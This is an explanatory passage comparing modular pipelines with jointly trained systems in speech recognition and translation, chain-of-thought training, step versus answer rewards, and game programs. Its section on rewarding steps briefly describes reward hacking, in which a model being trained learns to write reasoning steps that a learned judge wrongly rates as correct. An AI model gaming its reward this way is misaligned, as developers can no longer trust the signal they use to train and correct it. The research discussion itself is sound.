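Separate training also gives each stage its own objective. The word error rate counts a missing "not" and a missing "the" as one error each, though only the first reverses the meaning of the translation. Training a recogniser to reduce word errors therefore puts no extra weight on getting "not" right.

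### Passing on several weighted guesses

A cascade can recover part of the loss if the recogniser passes on several transcripts with their probabilities. In an invented example, someone says "the sale ends on Friday" and the system translates it into French.

| Transcript | Probability of transcript | Likeliest translation | Probability of translation, given transcript | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
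| The sail ends on Friday | 0.45 | La voile se termine vendredi | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| The sale ends on Friday | 0.40 | Les soldes se terminent vendredi | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| The sales end on Friday | 0.15 | Les soldes se terminent vendredi | 0.8 | 0.12 |

A cascade that keeps only the most likely transcript produces a sentence about a sail. If the system keeps all three transcripts, "les soldes" scores 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.44 and "la voile" only 0.27. The correct reading lost at the interface because it was split between two transcripts whose difference doesn't matter in French.

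Giving the translation model several transcripts only partly solves the problem, because the right one may not be among them and transcripts don't record intonation. It also takes more computation, since the model has to process every candidate. A lattice, a graph in which alternative transcripts share their common words, reduces that computation. According to Sperber and Paulik, lattices help most when the speech is hard to make out. *When End-to-End is Overkill* (2025) reports that combining several transcripts can significantly improve translation in more recent neural cascades too.

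The two Carnegie Mellon speech recognisers of the 1970s, Hearsay-II and Harpy, show how much information a system can lose by committing to a single early guess. When Hearsay-II proposed words from the sound alone, its proposals included only about 75% of the words spoken. The correct word ranked between fourth and fifth on average, against 20 or so wrong ones. Harpy delayed such decisions by using beam search, which keeps every partial path whose score is close enough to the best one. The search kept many paths where the sound was ambiguous and few where it was clear, which may partly explain why Harpy made fewer errors.

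### What joint training repairs, and what it costs

Joint training goes further because it uses the final error to adjust the earlier stages. Suppose an estimator predicts a parcel's weight w and volume v from a photograph, and a pricing stage computes the postage as y = 5w + v. The true weight and volume are both 3, in suitable units, so the correct postage is 18. The estimator has only one adjustable number, a, and outputs w = a and v = 4 − a, so it cannot get both right.

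If engineers train the estimator separately, to minimise (w − 3)² + (v − 3)², the best setting is a = 2. Both estimates are then 2, and the postage comes to 12. If they train on the final error (y − 18)² instead, the chain rule gives the slope for a by following each path from a to the postage:

- The slope of the loss with respect to y is 2 × (12 − 18) = −12.
- Through the weight, raising a by 1 adds 5 to the postage.
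- Through the volume, raising a by 1 takes 1 off the postage.
- The slope for a is therefore −12 × (5 − 1) = −48.

So a should rise, even though a = 2 was best by the estimator's own objective. Training continues until a = 3.5, which gives a weight of 3.5, a volume of 0.5 and a postage of exactly 18. Because of the factor of 5 in the calculation, the estimator's training now takes into account that an error in weight matters five times as much as the same error in volume, which separate training left out.

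*CV-18 NER* (2026) reports a large gain of this kind in finding and classifying names in Arabic speech. The best pipeline, a speech recogniser followed by a text model, had an error rate of 51.3 on one measure, compared with 37.0 for a single network. One wrong word inside a name usually made the pipeline get the whole name wrong. The study suggests that the single network could sometimes still identify the type of name from the sound.

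The parcel example also shows a drawback of joint training, which is that intermediate outputs lose their fixed meaning when only the final answer counts. The estimator's error on its original objective has risen from 2 to 6.5. One of its outputs is still labelled "volume", but anyone who used the figure of 0.5 to load a van would be badly misled.

Improving one part of a jointly trained system can make the whole worse. Suppose an engineer installs a scale that gives the correct weight of 3. In the separately trained chain, the postage improves from 12 to 17. In the jointly trained system, it falls from 18 to 15.5, because the overestimated weight had been making up for the underestimated volume. The engineer would have to retrain the rest of the system around the new part. Faults are also harder to locate for the same reason. In the separate chain, a wrong estimate points to a faulty estimator,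 but in the joint system both estimates are wrong even when the system is working as intended.

Joint training also needs examples that pair the initial input with the final output. For speech translation, these are recordings paired with translations, which are much scarcer than transcribed recordings or translated texts. Sperber and Paulik observe that many systems described as end-to-end therefore also train on transcripts and translated texts, which brings back some of a cascade's problems. On some tasks, training on the final answer alone fails altogether.

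### Speech recognition from the 1970s to 2026

In 1971 DARPA, the US defence research agency, set a five-year target for speech understanding. A system had to accept connected speech from many speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and a tightly restricted grammar, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. Harpy met the target, misunderstanding 5%. HWIM, a system of cooperating modules from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, misunderstood 56%, but its task was harder. Its grammar allowed an average of about 196 next words at each point in a sentence, compared with 33 for Harpy.

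In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) presents this contest as a victory for statistical methods based on hidden Markov models over human knowledge. Harpy fits this account poorly because its graph consisted largely of hand-written grammar and pronunciation rules. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* groups Harpy with the statistical systems because they all optimised every level of the problem together, while Hearsay's modules worked semi-independently. On this reading, researchers learned to avoid hard decisions between stages before they learned to do without designed knowledge.

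A hidden Markov model treats speech as produced by a sequence of hidden states, such as the beginning, middle and end of a phoneme. Each state has one set of probabilities for the sounds it produces and another for which state comes next. Engineers can estimate these probabilities from recordings. They can also nest phonemes within words and words within sentences, so that a single search identifies all three together. The model only had to be a good enough approximation, though linguists objected that no natural language has such a simple structure. In 1987 a system of this type, Sphinx, became the first to recognise continuous speech with a large vocabulary from speakers it had not been trained on.

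Until about 2010, the leading speech recognition systems scored sounds with mixtures of bell-shaped probability curves. Neural networks then replaced these mixtures, while the hidden Markov model, the dictionary and the search remained. Prabhavalkar and colleagues credit deep learning with cutting word error rates by more than half.

Single networks soon competed with these hybrids on recordings of American telephone calls. The network in *Deep Speech* (2014) had a word error rate of 25.9% after training on 300 hours of calls. With 2,300 hours, the rate fell to 16.0%, compared with 18.4% for the best earlier system. For *Deep Speech 2* (2015), the same group used 11,940 hours of English speech and cut its error rates by up to 43%.

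The next landmark came from a modular system. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Xiong, Droppo and colleagues combined several neural acoustic models with several neural language models. On calls between strangers, their system got 5.8% of words wrong, and professional transcribers got 5.9% wrong. On calls between friends and relatives, the system got 11.0% wrong, compared with 19.3% for Deep Speech two years earlier. A team at IBM then ran its own tests of human transcribers and concluded in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that no machine had reached human accuracy yet, even on the easier calls between strangers.

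By 2023 single networks had overtaken the hybrids. In the survey by Prabhavalkar and colleagues, the best single network trained on 300 hours of telephone calls had an error rate of 5.4%, compared with 6.6% for the best hybrid. On audiobooks, the error rates were 1.8% and 2.3% for clear recordings and 3.7% and 4.9% for harder ones. The telephone systems had no more training data than in 2014, when Deep Speech, trained on 300 hours, was far behind the hybrids. The point at which a learned system overtakes a designed one therefore depends on training methods as well as data. Prabhavalkar and colleagues attribute much of the general progress to new architectures and to data augmentation, here the masking of parts of the audio features. On audiobooks, networks also benefited from up to 60,000 hours of recordings without transcripts.

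*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 speech recognisers as of March 2026. The best had an average word error rate of 5.42% on short English recordings. Six of the top ten joined an audio encoder to a large language model, as Alibaba's recogniser does.

For long recordings, speech recognisers often use an extra hand-designed stage, a program that cuts the audio into pieces and joins the transcripts back together. This can easily lose words at the cuts. *ParaASR* (2026) describes a recogniser that handles long recordings without this stage. On long versions of the harder audiobook recordings, this recogniser got 2.90% of words wrong, compared with 3.48% for the best of four other systems.

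### Translation: rules, phrases, networks and language models

Early translation programs relied on hand-written dictionaries and grammars. Some parsed a sentence into an interlingua, a representation of its meaning independent of any particular language, and generated the translation from that. Phrase-based systems replaced most of these rules with statistics. They learned a large table of phrase pairs from translated documents, and used separate models to score the order of the phrases and the fluency of the result. They then searched for the translation with the best combined score.

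Neural translation replaced the table and the separate models with one network trained on pairs of sentences. In 2016 Google reported that its neural system made 60% fewer errors on average than its phrase-based one when people judged translations of simple, isolated sentences. The following year, in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles measured how the comparison depends on training data. They trained both kinds of system to translate English into Spanish and scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations (higher is better).

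| English words in training data | Phrase-based system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

The neural system was nearly useless with little data but beat the phrase-based system with a lot, as in the toy example with two crossing curves. Because the phrase-based system had separate parts, its language model could also be trained on additional Spanish text. When Koehn and Knowles did this, the system's score with the full dataset rose from 28.4 to 30.4, which removed most of the neural system's lead.

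General language models came next. Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025) note in *Hearing to Translate* that these models have matched or beaten specialised systems in recent editions of WMT, the field's annual contest, and can translate well without further training for the task. The most successful translation component is therefore no longer one designed for translation.

### Cascades and speech language models

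Papi and colleagues compared 22 speech translation systems, including 12 cascades and 6 speech language models (language models extended to take in sound). Cascades were the most reliable overall, but the best speech language models matched or beat them in several conditions. Networks that translate speech without a large language model did worse than both. In a small human evaluation, the leading cascade averaged 81.7 out of 100 and the leading speech language model 80.4.

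Papi and colleagues also compared systems built on the same language model, Qwen3. The speech version, Qwen3-Omni, generally did better than the cascades. On one benchmark for translating English speech, it scored 94.4 and the best cascade scored 93.1. Part of the cascades' overall success therefore probably comes from being free to choose the strongest components, rather than from any advantage in passing on a transcript.

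A model with access to the sound does not necessarily use it. Billa compared three open speech language models with cascades that joined the recogniser Whisper to the same language model each one contains. One of the three, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its matching cascade when sorting news by topic. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Tests on the internal vectors of two of the speech models showed that the models formed something close to a transcript and depended on it. All three did worse than the cascades at recognising emotion, although they received the speaker's tone of voice and the cascades' language models did not.

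The evidence conflicts on whether cascades or speech language models handle noise better. When Billa mixed in other voices as loud as the speaker, a cascade's accuracy at judging sentiment dropped by 2.6 percentage points, and that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash by 10.2. Papi and colleagues found that all but one of their speech language models handled noise at least as well as the cascades, whose recognisers often invented words that the language model then translated. The tasks may explain the difference, because a damaged transcript can still contain enough to tell praise from complaint, while a translation needs nearly every word. The two studies also tested mostly different models.

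End-to-end models sound more natural than cascades when the output is also speech. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), Qwen3-Omni scored 4.32 on an automatic measure of naturalness for translations out of English, well ahead of the cascades. The ranking on translation accuracy changed with the test set and the metric.

Commercial voice agents have mostly kept the chain. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) lists Vapi and Retell among the platforms that chain a recogniser, a language model and a synthesiser. One reason it gives is that, until recently, no open speech-to-speech model supported function calling, in which a language model triggers an action in other software, such as looking up an order. *X-Talk* (2025) argues that a carefully built chain can equal or beat a single end-to-end model in conversation, partly because engineers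 can add specialised modules for emotion or background sounds.

### Where designed stages survive

In both fields, learned models now do most of the processing within stages, but people still often decide where to divide the task, partly because data are scarce. Prabhavalkar and colleagues found that single networks excel with abundant training data but do not adapt well to having little. A cascade can learn from unrelated sets of transcribed recordings and translated texts. A designed interface also reduces how much the system must learn, as the Tatar recogniser showed.

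Custom vocabulary is another reason to keep some components separate. Unusual surnames and product names rarely appear in a single network's training data, and retraining the network for each customer would be expensive. When Google put its first single-network recogniser on a phone in 2019, it added a separate mechanism that favours words likely to come up in context. Prabhavalkar and colleagues call this mechanism critical to accuracy across varied requests. The 2021 version still used an additional language model to help with rare names. In a classical recogniser, engineers can adapt to a new subject by replacing the language model without changing the acoustic model.

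A transcript also helps engineers locate faults. If a voice agent cancels the wrong order, an engineer can read the transcript to see whether the recogniser misheard the number or the language model mishandled it. Having separate stages also makes some faults easy to fix. Papi and colleagues tested how well systems preserve the gender of people mentioned in a sentence. When Whisper fed the general language model Gemma 3, accuracy was 26% lower for women than for men. With Tower+, a language model specialised for translation, accuracy was about 4% higher for women than for men, without retraining the recogniser.

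Being able to swap parts can even help in designing a system without separate stages. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) describes a cascade that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. The team chose a cascade partly because cascades had done best in the previous year's contest. The team also expects to learn from it which audio and text components would be worth merging into a speech language model later.

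## When training on the final answer alone fails

Joint training uses the final error to correct every stage. On some tasks, the final error carries almost no information about any one stage until the others work, so learning never starts. Intermediate labels, which are correct answers for steps within the task, can make the same task easy to learn.

### The parity of line drawings

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) built a task from two easy parts. The input is a set of k small images, each showing one straight line of random length, position and angle that slopes either up or down. The correct output is the parity of the number of downward-sloping lines, +1 if it is even and −1 if it is odd.

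In their system, a convolutional network gives each image a score, and a second network turns the k scores into one prediction. The researchers trained this system in two ways. In the end-to-end version, the loss measured only whether the parity was right. In the other version, the loss also measured whether each image's score matched the slope of its line. End-to-end training ran for 20,000 steps and worked for one and two images, but made no progress with three. With intermediate labels, the system trained for only 2,500 steps and quickly learned the task for every number of images tested, up to four.

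A simplified calculation shows why a third image matters so much. Suppose the first network guesses each slope correctly 55% of the time, and the second network combines the guesses perfectly. Let ρ be twice the accuracy minus 1, so that ρ is 0 for pure guessing, 1 for perfection and 0.1 here. If the errors on different images are independent, the agreement between predicted and true parity for k images, measured on the same scale, is ρ^k. This agreement rises with ρ at a rate of kρ^(k−1), which is 0.2 for two images and 0.03 for three.

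| Images | Accuracy on the parity | Rate at which better guesses improve the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1 |
| 2 | 50.5% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 50.05% | 0.03 |
| 4 | 50.005% | 0.004 |

With intermediate labels, the rate is 1 for every image, however many there are. Each training step estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, and the random variation between batches does not shrink along with the signal. In the real experiment, the second network also starts untrained, which makes the problem worse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measured the signal-to-noise ratio at the start of end-to-end training and found that with three images it was already so low that noise and rounding errors could hide the signal completely.

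They also proved a bound for an idealised version of the task. They define the signal as the amount by which the gradient would differ if a different rule were the true one. If the gradient is nearly the same whichever rule is true, following it cannot reveal the right one. For k inputs of d numbers each, the signal is at most

G² × O(√(k log d / d))^k,

where G limits how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. Since the images have 784 pixels, the quantity in brackets is small (constants aside), and it is raised to the power k.

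Another version of the problem leaves out the images. The input is a string of d bits, and the network has to report whether the number of ones in some fixed but unknown subset of them is even or odd. There are 2^d subsets, and any two of the resulting rules agree on exactly half of all inputs. The bound on the signal is G²/2^d, so each added bit halves it. This bound applies to every architecture, however deep or wide. In the experiments, learning stopped at around 30 bits.

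The difficulty lies in the training method. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, point out that Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the hidden subset from a number of examples roughly proportional to d. Networks can also learn parity by gradient descent from specially constructed starting weights. Parity is an extreme case, because getting most of the steps right does not reduce the final error. In speech translation, recognising one more word usually makes the translation a little better, so partial progress does reduce the error. The parity result is a warning about tasks in which several steps must all be right before the answer improves, and it is hard to say how many practical tasks are like that.

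### Stacked modules, and what has changed since 2017

Glasmachers found a similar failure in a chain of modules that only has to copy its input. Each module receives one of ten symbols, passes it through a bottleneck of four units, and should output the same symbol. A module has 94 weights and learns this easily when trained alone. Each module added to the chain raised the training effort about tenfold. With five modules, 8 of 10 runs had not solved the task after a billion gradient computations.

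Adding the same modules to a working network could stop it from learning. Glasmachers placed them on top of a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.3% accuracy on its own. With one module, accuracy was still nearly 99%. With two, only 3 of 10 runs learned to recognise all ten digits. With four, no run learned anything, even when the digit network started with well-tuned filters.

Much of this probably comes from the design of the modules. The four units use the sigmoid function, whose slope never exceeds 1/4. Each module then converts its output to ten probabilities. Before training, these are all close to 0.1, so each has a slope of about 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. An error signal passing back through an untrained module shrinks by both factors, unless large weights make up for them.

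Engineers now have standard remedies for this. A residual connection adds a module's input to its output, giving y = x + f(x). The slope is 1 + f′(x), so the error signal gets through even when f is untrained. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft used such connections to train an image network with 152 layers. Normalisation also helps by rescaling the values between layers so that units stay in the range where their slopes are useful. Residual connections would make Glasmachers' copying task almost trivial, since the symbol could travel along them. But the symbol would then bypass the bottleneck, so this doesn't help an engineer who wants all information to pass through a particular interface, such as a list of phonemes.

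Residual connections and normalisation do not solve parity. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) trained a transformer with both features, the same size as the language model BERT-base, on a 32-bit version of the hidden-subset problem. It learned nothing from the final answer alone in more than 2 million steps, but learned the task easily when given intermediate labels.

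The failure in Glasmachers' other experiment is harder to attribute to vanishing error signals. A simulated robot had to plan five moves ahead on a small grid. One module learned to predict the effect of each move, and another learned to choose moves using those predictions. Trained together, they succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot learned to turn on the spot, which avoided penalties but never reached the goal. The prediction module relied on the other module to explore, which in turn needed accurate predictions. Each module learned without trouble when trained separately. Glasmachers calls the test problems "somewhat contrived" and leaves open whether real systems will run into such limits.

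Modules trained separately each need an objective, but it doesn't have to come from human labels. In *Putting An End to End-to-End*, Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019) divided an image network into three modules and blocked all error signals between them. Each module learned to produce vectors for patches of an image, so that it could use one patch's vector to recognise those of nearby patches. A simple classifier that used the final vectors was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 80.5% for a network trained end to end on the same kind of objective. This difference was well within the variation between runs. Training the first module alone took 2.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 7.0 for training all three at once.

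When Löwe and colleagues instead trained each module to name the object in the image, accuracy was 65.2%, compared with 71.4% for end-to-end training on the same labels. The early modules had presumably discarded information that the later ones needed. How well separate training works therefore depends on the objective someone chooses for each part.

### Independent checks and very rare failures

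Dividing a system can also reduce the data needed to show that it is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, made this argument for self-driving cars. If a system fails once in a billion cases, engineers need about a billion test cases to expect one failure. With far fewer cases, they cannot distinguish this system from one that fails twice as often.

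Suppose, however, that an accident of some type happens only if T separate checks all fail. One might be a camera that detects vehicles, and another a radar that does the same. Write g for the accident and z_t for a failure of check t. The probability of the accident is then

P(g) = P(z₁) × P(z₂ | z₁) × … × P(z_T | z₁, …, z_{T−1}).

Now assume that earlier failures make each check at most c times as likely to fail as usual. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call this c-approximate independence. Replacing every factor by its upper limit gives

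P(g) ≤ c^T ∏ P(z_t).

If three checks each fail once in a million cases and c = 1.1, the bound is 1.1³ × 10^(−18), or about 1.3 × 10^(−18). Engineers could never confirm such a figure by testing the whole system. But by the paper's formula, they would need only about 16 million cases without a failure to confirm the three separate failure rates with 95% confidence.

The result depends heavily on c. If c is 1,000, the same bound is 10^(−9), almost a billion times higher. If the three checks always fail together, the accident happens once in a million cases, and the second and third checks add nothing. Measuring c is also hard. To confirm that the second check still fails only about once in a million cases when the first has failed, engineers would need to observe around a million failures of the first check, or around 10^12 cases in total. In practice, they have to argue for a low c from what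 they know about the system.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do give such arguments. A vehicle directly ahead is close, so it is easier to detect than most, and unusual vehicles are more often at the side of the road than directly ahead. These arguments are reasonable, but a single cause can still defeat several checks. Wet snow across the front of a car, for example, might block both a camera and a radar. Their bound for the full system also has a term for failures while every module works properly. They take this term to be close to zero and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example, but it also covers any hazard for which nobody built a module.

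The bound also holds for learned checks, such as two networks with different sensors, if their failures are nearly independent. Engineers can add a separate check to a system trained end to end, as they do with validation layers in cars. This is an argument for redundancy, which is easier to arrange and test in a modular design.

### Written steps as intermediate labels

A language model can write out intermediate results, called a chain of thought, before it answers. If its training examples contain such steps, each step acts as an intermediate label. This can greatly improve accuracy, even in simple arithmetic. Wies and colleagues cite a study in which a language model added eight-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy when its training examples included the written calculations, and about 35% when they didn't.

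For the hidden-subset problem, Wies and colleagues had the model write the parity of each pair of relevant bits, then the parity of each pair of results, and so on until one value remained. If the relevant bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the first pair is odd and the second is even, so the total is odd. Each parity depends on only two earlier values, however long the input is. They proved that the number of training steps a simple network needs to learn the task this way grows polynomially with the number of bits, whereas ordinary gradient descent without the intermediate labels needs exponentially many.

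Errors could still build up, because the model is trained to continue from correct earlier steps but in use must continue from its own, which may be wrong. But the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. With 15 steps that each go wrong 0.1% of the time, it is at most 1.5%.

The proof extends to any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, given enough intermediate labels. The construction needs a label for the output of each logic gate in a circuit that computes the function. Anyone who could supply all those labels would already know how to do the task, which limits the result's usefulness. Wies and colleagues leave open how few labels would be enough.

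Kim and Suzuki proved a stronger result for a small transformer whose design suits the task. It learns a hidden parity in a single gradient update when it is given the correct intermediate steps in training. It can also learn efficiently when it builds on its own steps instead, but then it needs extra data to check whether those steps are consistent.

Written steps also extend what a transformer can compute. A shallow transformer can represent parity, so the only difficulty there is finding the right weights. Other tasks need more sequential operations than a single pass through a fixed number of layers can perform. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests one such task, combining a long list of rearrangements of five objects into a single rearrangement. Small transformers trained to write the running result solved this at every length tested, from 8 to 128 rearrangements.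 Erasing the written steps reduced accuracy to chance. Transformers trained without steps solved only short lists, though deeper ones handled somewhat longer lists.

He and colleagues also erased the reasoning of openly available language models on two sets of competition math problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the tokens (words and pieces of words) lowered it as much as erasing all the reasoning. Some of this loss is unsurprising, because a chain of reasoning often states the answer before it ends.

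### Rewarding the steps or the answer

Once a model writes out its reasoning, its developers can reward each step or only the final answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an answer reward as 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. A step reward adds up scores for the intermediate steps. Answer rewards take little effort to compute when a program can check the answer, but they don't show which step went wrong. Step rewards do, but someone or something has to judge every step.

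*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is an early DeepMind comparison of the two kinds of feedback. It used a language model with 70 billion weights and school-level word problems. In each case below, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a reward model helped choose one. The reward model is a second network trained to predict whether a solution is correct. "Flawed reasoning" is the share of correct answers reached with at least one wrong step.

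| Training of the model | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt, then answer rewards | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human-written solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human-written solutions, then answer rewards | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation of human-written solutions, then step rewards | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Both kinds of supervision produced about equally good answers, but a model trained almost entirely on answers more often reached them by faulty reasoning. Rewarding answers did not worsen the reasoning of a model that had first imitated human solutions (third row). The figures for reasoning are imprecise, however. The 12.4% could be anything from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on whether one rater or both had to object to a step.

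*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder problems. The OpenAI team paid people to judge 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. A reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct solution for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a simple vote among solutions.

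In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained reward models on the same solutions with either step labels or final-answer labels, and step labels still did better. Both kinds of label carry the same information about a correct solution, but step labels also show where the first mistake is in an incorrect one, so the advantage must come from that extra information. However, the experiment used these reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Training is a harder test because the model being trained can learn to produce steps that the reward model wrongly rates as correct.

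This weakness, usually called reward hacking, was one reason the Chinese company DeepSeek did not use step rewards to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the best-known reasoning model of 2025. DeepSeek started from an existing language model and trained it by reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the reward depended only on whether the answer was right and whether the output had the required format. As training went on, the model wrote longer responses, solved more problems, and began to reconsider its earlier steps.

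DeepSeek tried rewarding individual reasoning steps but abandoned the approach. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the company's reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a learned judge can also lead to reward hacking, and retraining the judge adds work.

When DeepSeek trained a model with answer rewards alone, its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company addressed this in the released model. DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of readable worked examples. It also added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. The released model performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek's experience shows that answer rewards can be enough for high accuracy, but its developers still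 partly designed the form of the reasoning.

Researchers have since looked for ways to reward individual steps without relying fully on a learned judge. *VeriGate* (2026) aims to combine step scores with a reliable check of the final answer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains a step judge on a few step labels and many more answer labels, and reports consistent gains over earlier step judges, including in reinforcement learning. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with programmed checks of each step, much as proof checkers do in mathematics. These checks need no step labels and are harder to fool, but they are possible only where people can specify in advance what counts as a valid step.

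### Why answer rewards work after pre-training

A training signal based on the final answer worked for DeepSeek, though it was useless in the parity results, because DeepSeek started with a pre-trained model. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text.

Rewards for the final answer can only reinforce successes that the model already produces occasionally. DeepSeek used the same method as Alibaba used for its speech recogniser, comparing the reward for each attempt with the average for a group of attempts. If every attempt fails, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that guesses the product of two five-digit numbers is right about once in 10^10 attempts, so a group of 16 will almost never contain a success. If the model is right 5% of the time, about 56% of such groups contain at least one success.

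Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, tested this explanation on parity. They trained small transformers on strings of 50 bits. A quarter of the examples gave the running parity after each bit and then the answer, while the rest gave only the answer. After more than 10 million examples, a model that always chose the most probable next token still did no better than chance. It had learned to solve the problem by writing out the steps, but it usually skipped them and guessed. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer then quickly raised accuracy from 50% to 100%.

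Out of 100 sampled responses, about 25 are long and correct. The other 75 are short, and about half of those are correct by luck. If training keeps only the correct responses, long ones make up 25 out of 62.5, or 40%. The odds of a long response double each round, so the share then rises to 57% and 73%. A model that always takes the most probable next token begins to write out the steps once the share passes one third. Even if only 1% of responses were long at first, six rounds would raise the share above one third. Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a simplified model with a reward that checks every step, but in their experiments a reward for the final answer usually worked as well.

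In this experiment, the intermediate labels came from the pre-training text, and the reward only made the model use what it had learned from them. The same is probably true of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its developers didn't supply labelled steps for reinforcement learning, but web text contains many worked solutions that people wrote for other people, so the model had not learned to reason from final answers alone.

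Rewarding correct answers can also improve a model beyond what it learns from worked examples. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which came with written reasoning. With reinforcement learning, it soon matched the accuracy of a model trained on written reasoning for every problem. It then kept improving, and its solutions no longer resembled those in the training set. The researchers attribute this later gain to knowledge from Llama's pre-training.

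Training on the final answer alone fails if pre-training has not gone far enough. On parity, models that switched to reinforcement learning too early sometimes learned to write longer responses without learning to get them right. In multiplication, rewarding only the final answer worked well for five-digit numbers when a quarter of the pre-training examples included the steps. With seven-digit numbers and steps in only a tenth of the examples, the models never learned to write out the steps during pre-training, so reinforcement learning had no correct answers to reward.

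## Written knowledge, search and self-play in games and mathematics

Reinforcement learning cannot start if every attempt fails. Two-player games avoid this problem, because when a program plays a copy of itself, one side usually wins however badly both play. Learning from such games, known as self-play, let researchers at DeepMind remove nearly all the human-written strategy from game programs between 2015 and 2019.

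### The parts of a game program

Every game program needs the rules, which determine the legal moves and the winner. Most also have an evaluation function, which scores a position without playing it out, and a search, which tries sequences of moves and evaluates the positions they lead to.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes these parts in the 2016 version of Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish evaluated a position by adding up hand-designed features, such as pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces, each multiplied by a weight. The developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

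Stockfish's search assumed that each player would choose the best available move. It saved time through alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the choice. If move A leads to an even game at worst, and the program finds a reply to move B that wins a knight for the opponent, it can drop B without looking at any other reply. Some of Stockfish's other shortcuts could change the choice. One assumed that making a move is better than passing, which is false in some endgames. People also supplied a book of opening moves and tables of perfect play for positions with up to six or seven pieces.

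IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a similar design and could search about 200 million positions a second. Sutton credits its victory to massive search, but people had also put a lot of chess knowledge into its evaluation function.

### Learning Go from people, then without them

This approach did not work for Go. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, compared with 35 in chess, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found successful rules of thumb for the game. A program therefore had to learn to judge positions.

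*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo learned from human games and self-play. Its policy network learned to predict the next move from 30 million positions in games between people. It was right 57.0% of the time with additional hand-designed inputs and 55.7% with only the board and recent moves. The value network learned to predict the winner. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions differ by one stone but share an outcome. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on one position from each of 30 million self-play games, which brought the error to 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions.

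AlphaGo also kept an older way of judging positions, the rollout, which plays a game quickly to the end and records who wins. The rollouts chose moves using small, hand-designed patterns of stones. They predicted human moves only 24.2% of the time, but took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3,000 for the policy network. AlphaGo played best when it gave the value network and the rollouts equal weight.

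AlphaGo Zero removed the human games, the rollouts and the designed inputs. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with a single network with random weights that outputs both a probability for each move and a prediction of the winner. A Monte Carlo tree search then improves on the network's choices. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

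Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through the move, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times earlier simulations chose it, N is the sum of n over all moves, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves to which the network gives a high probability or that the search has rarely tried.

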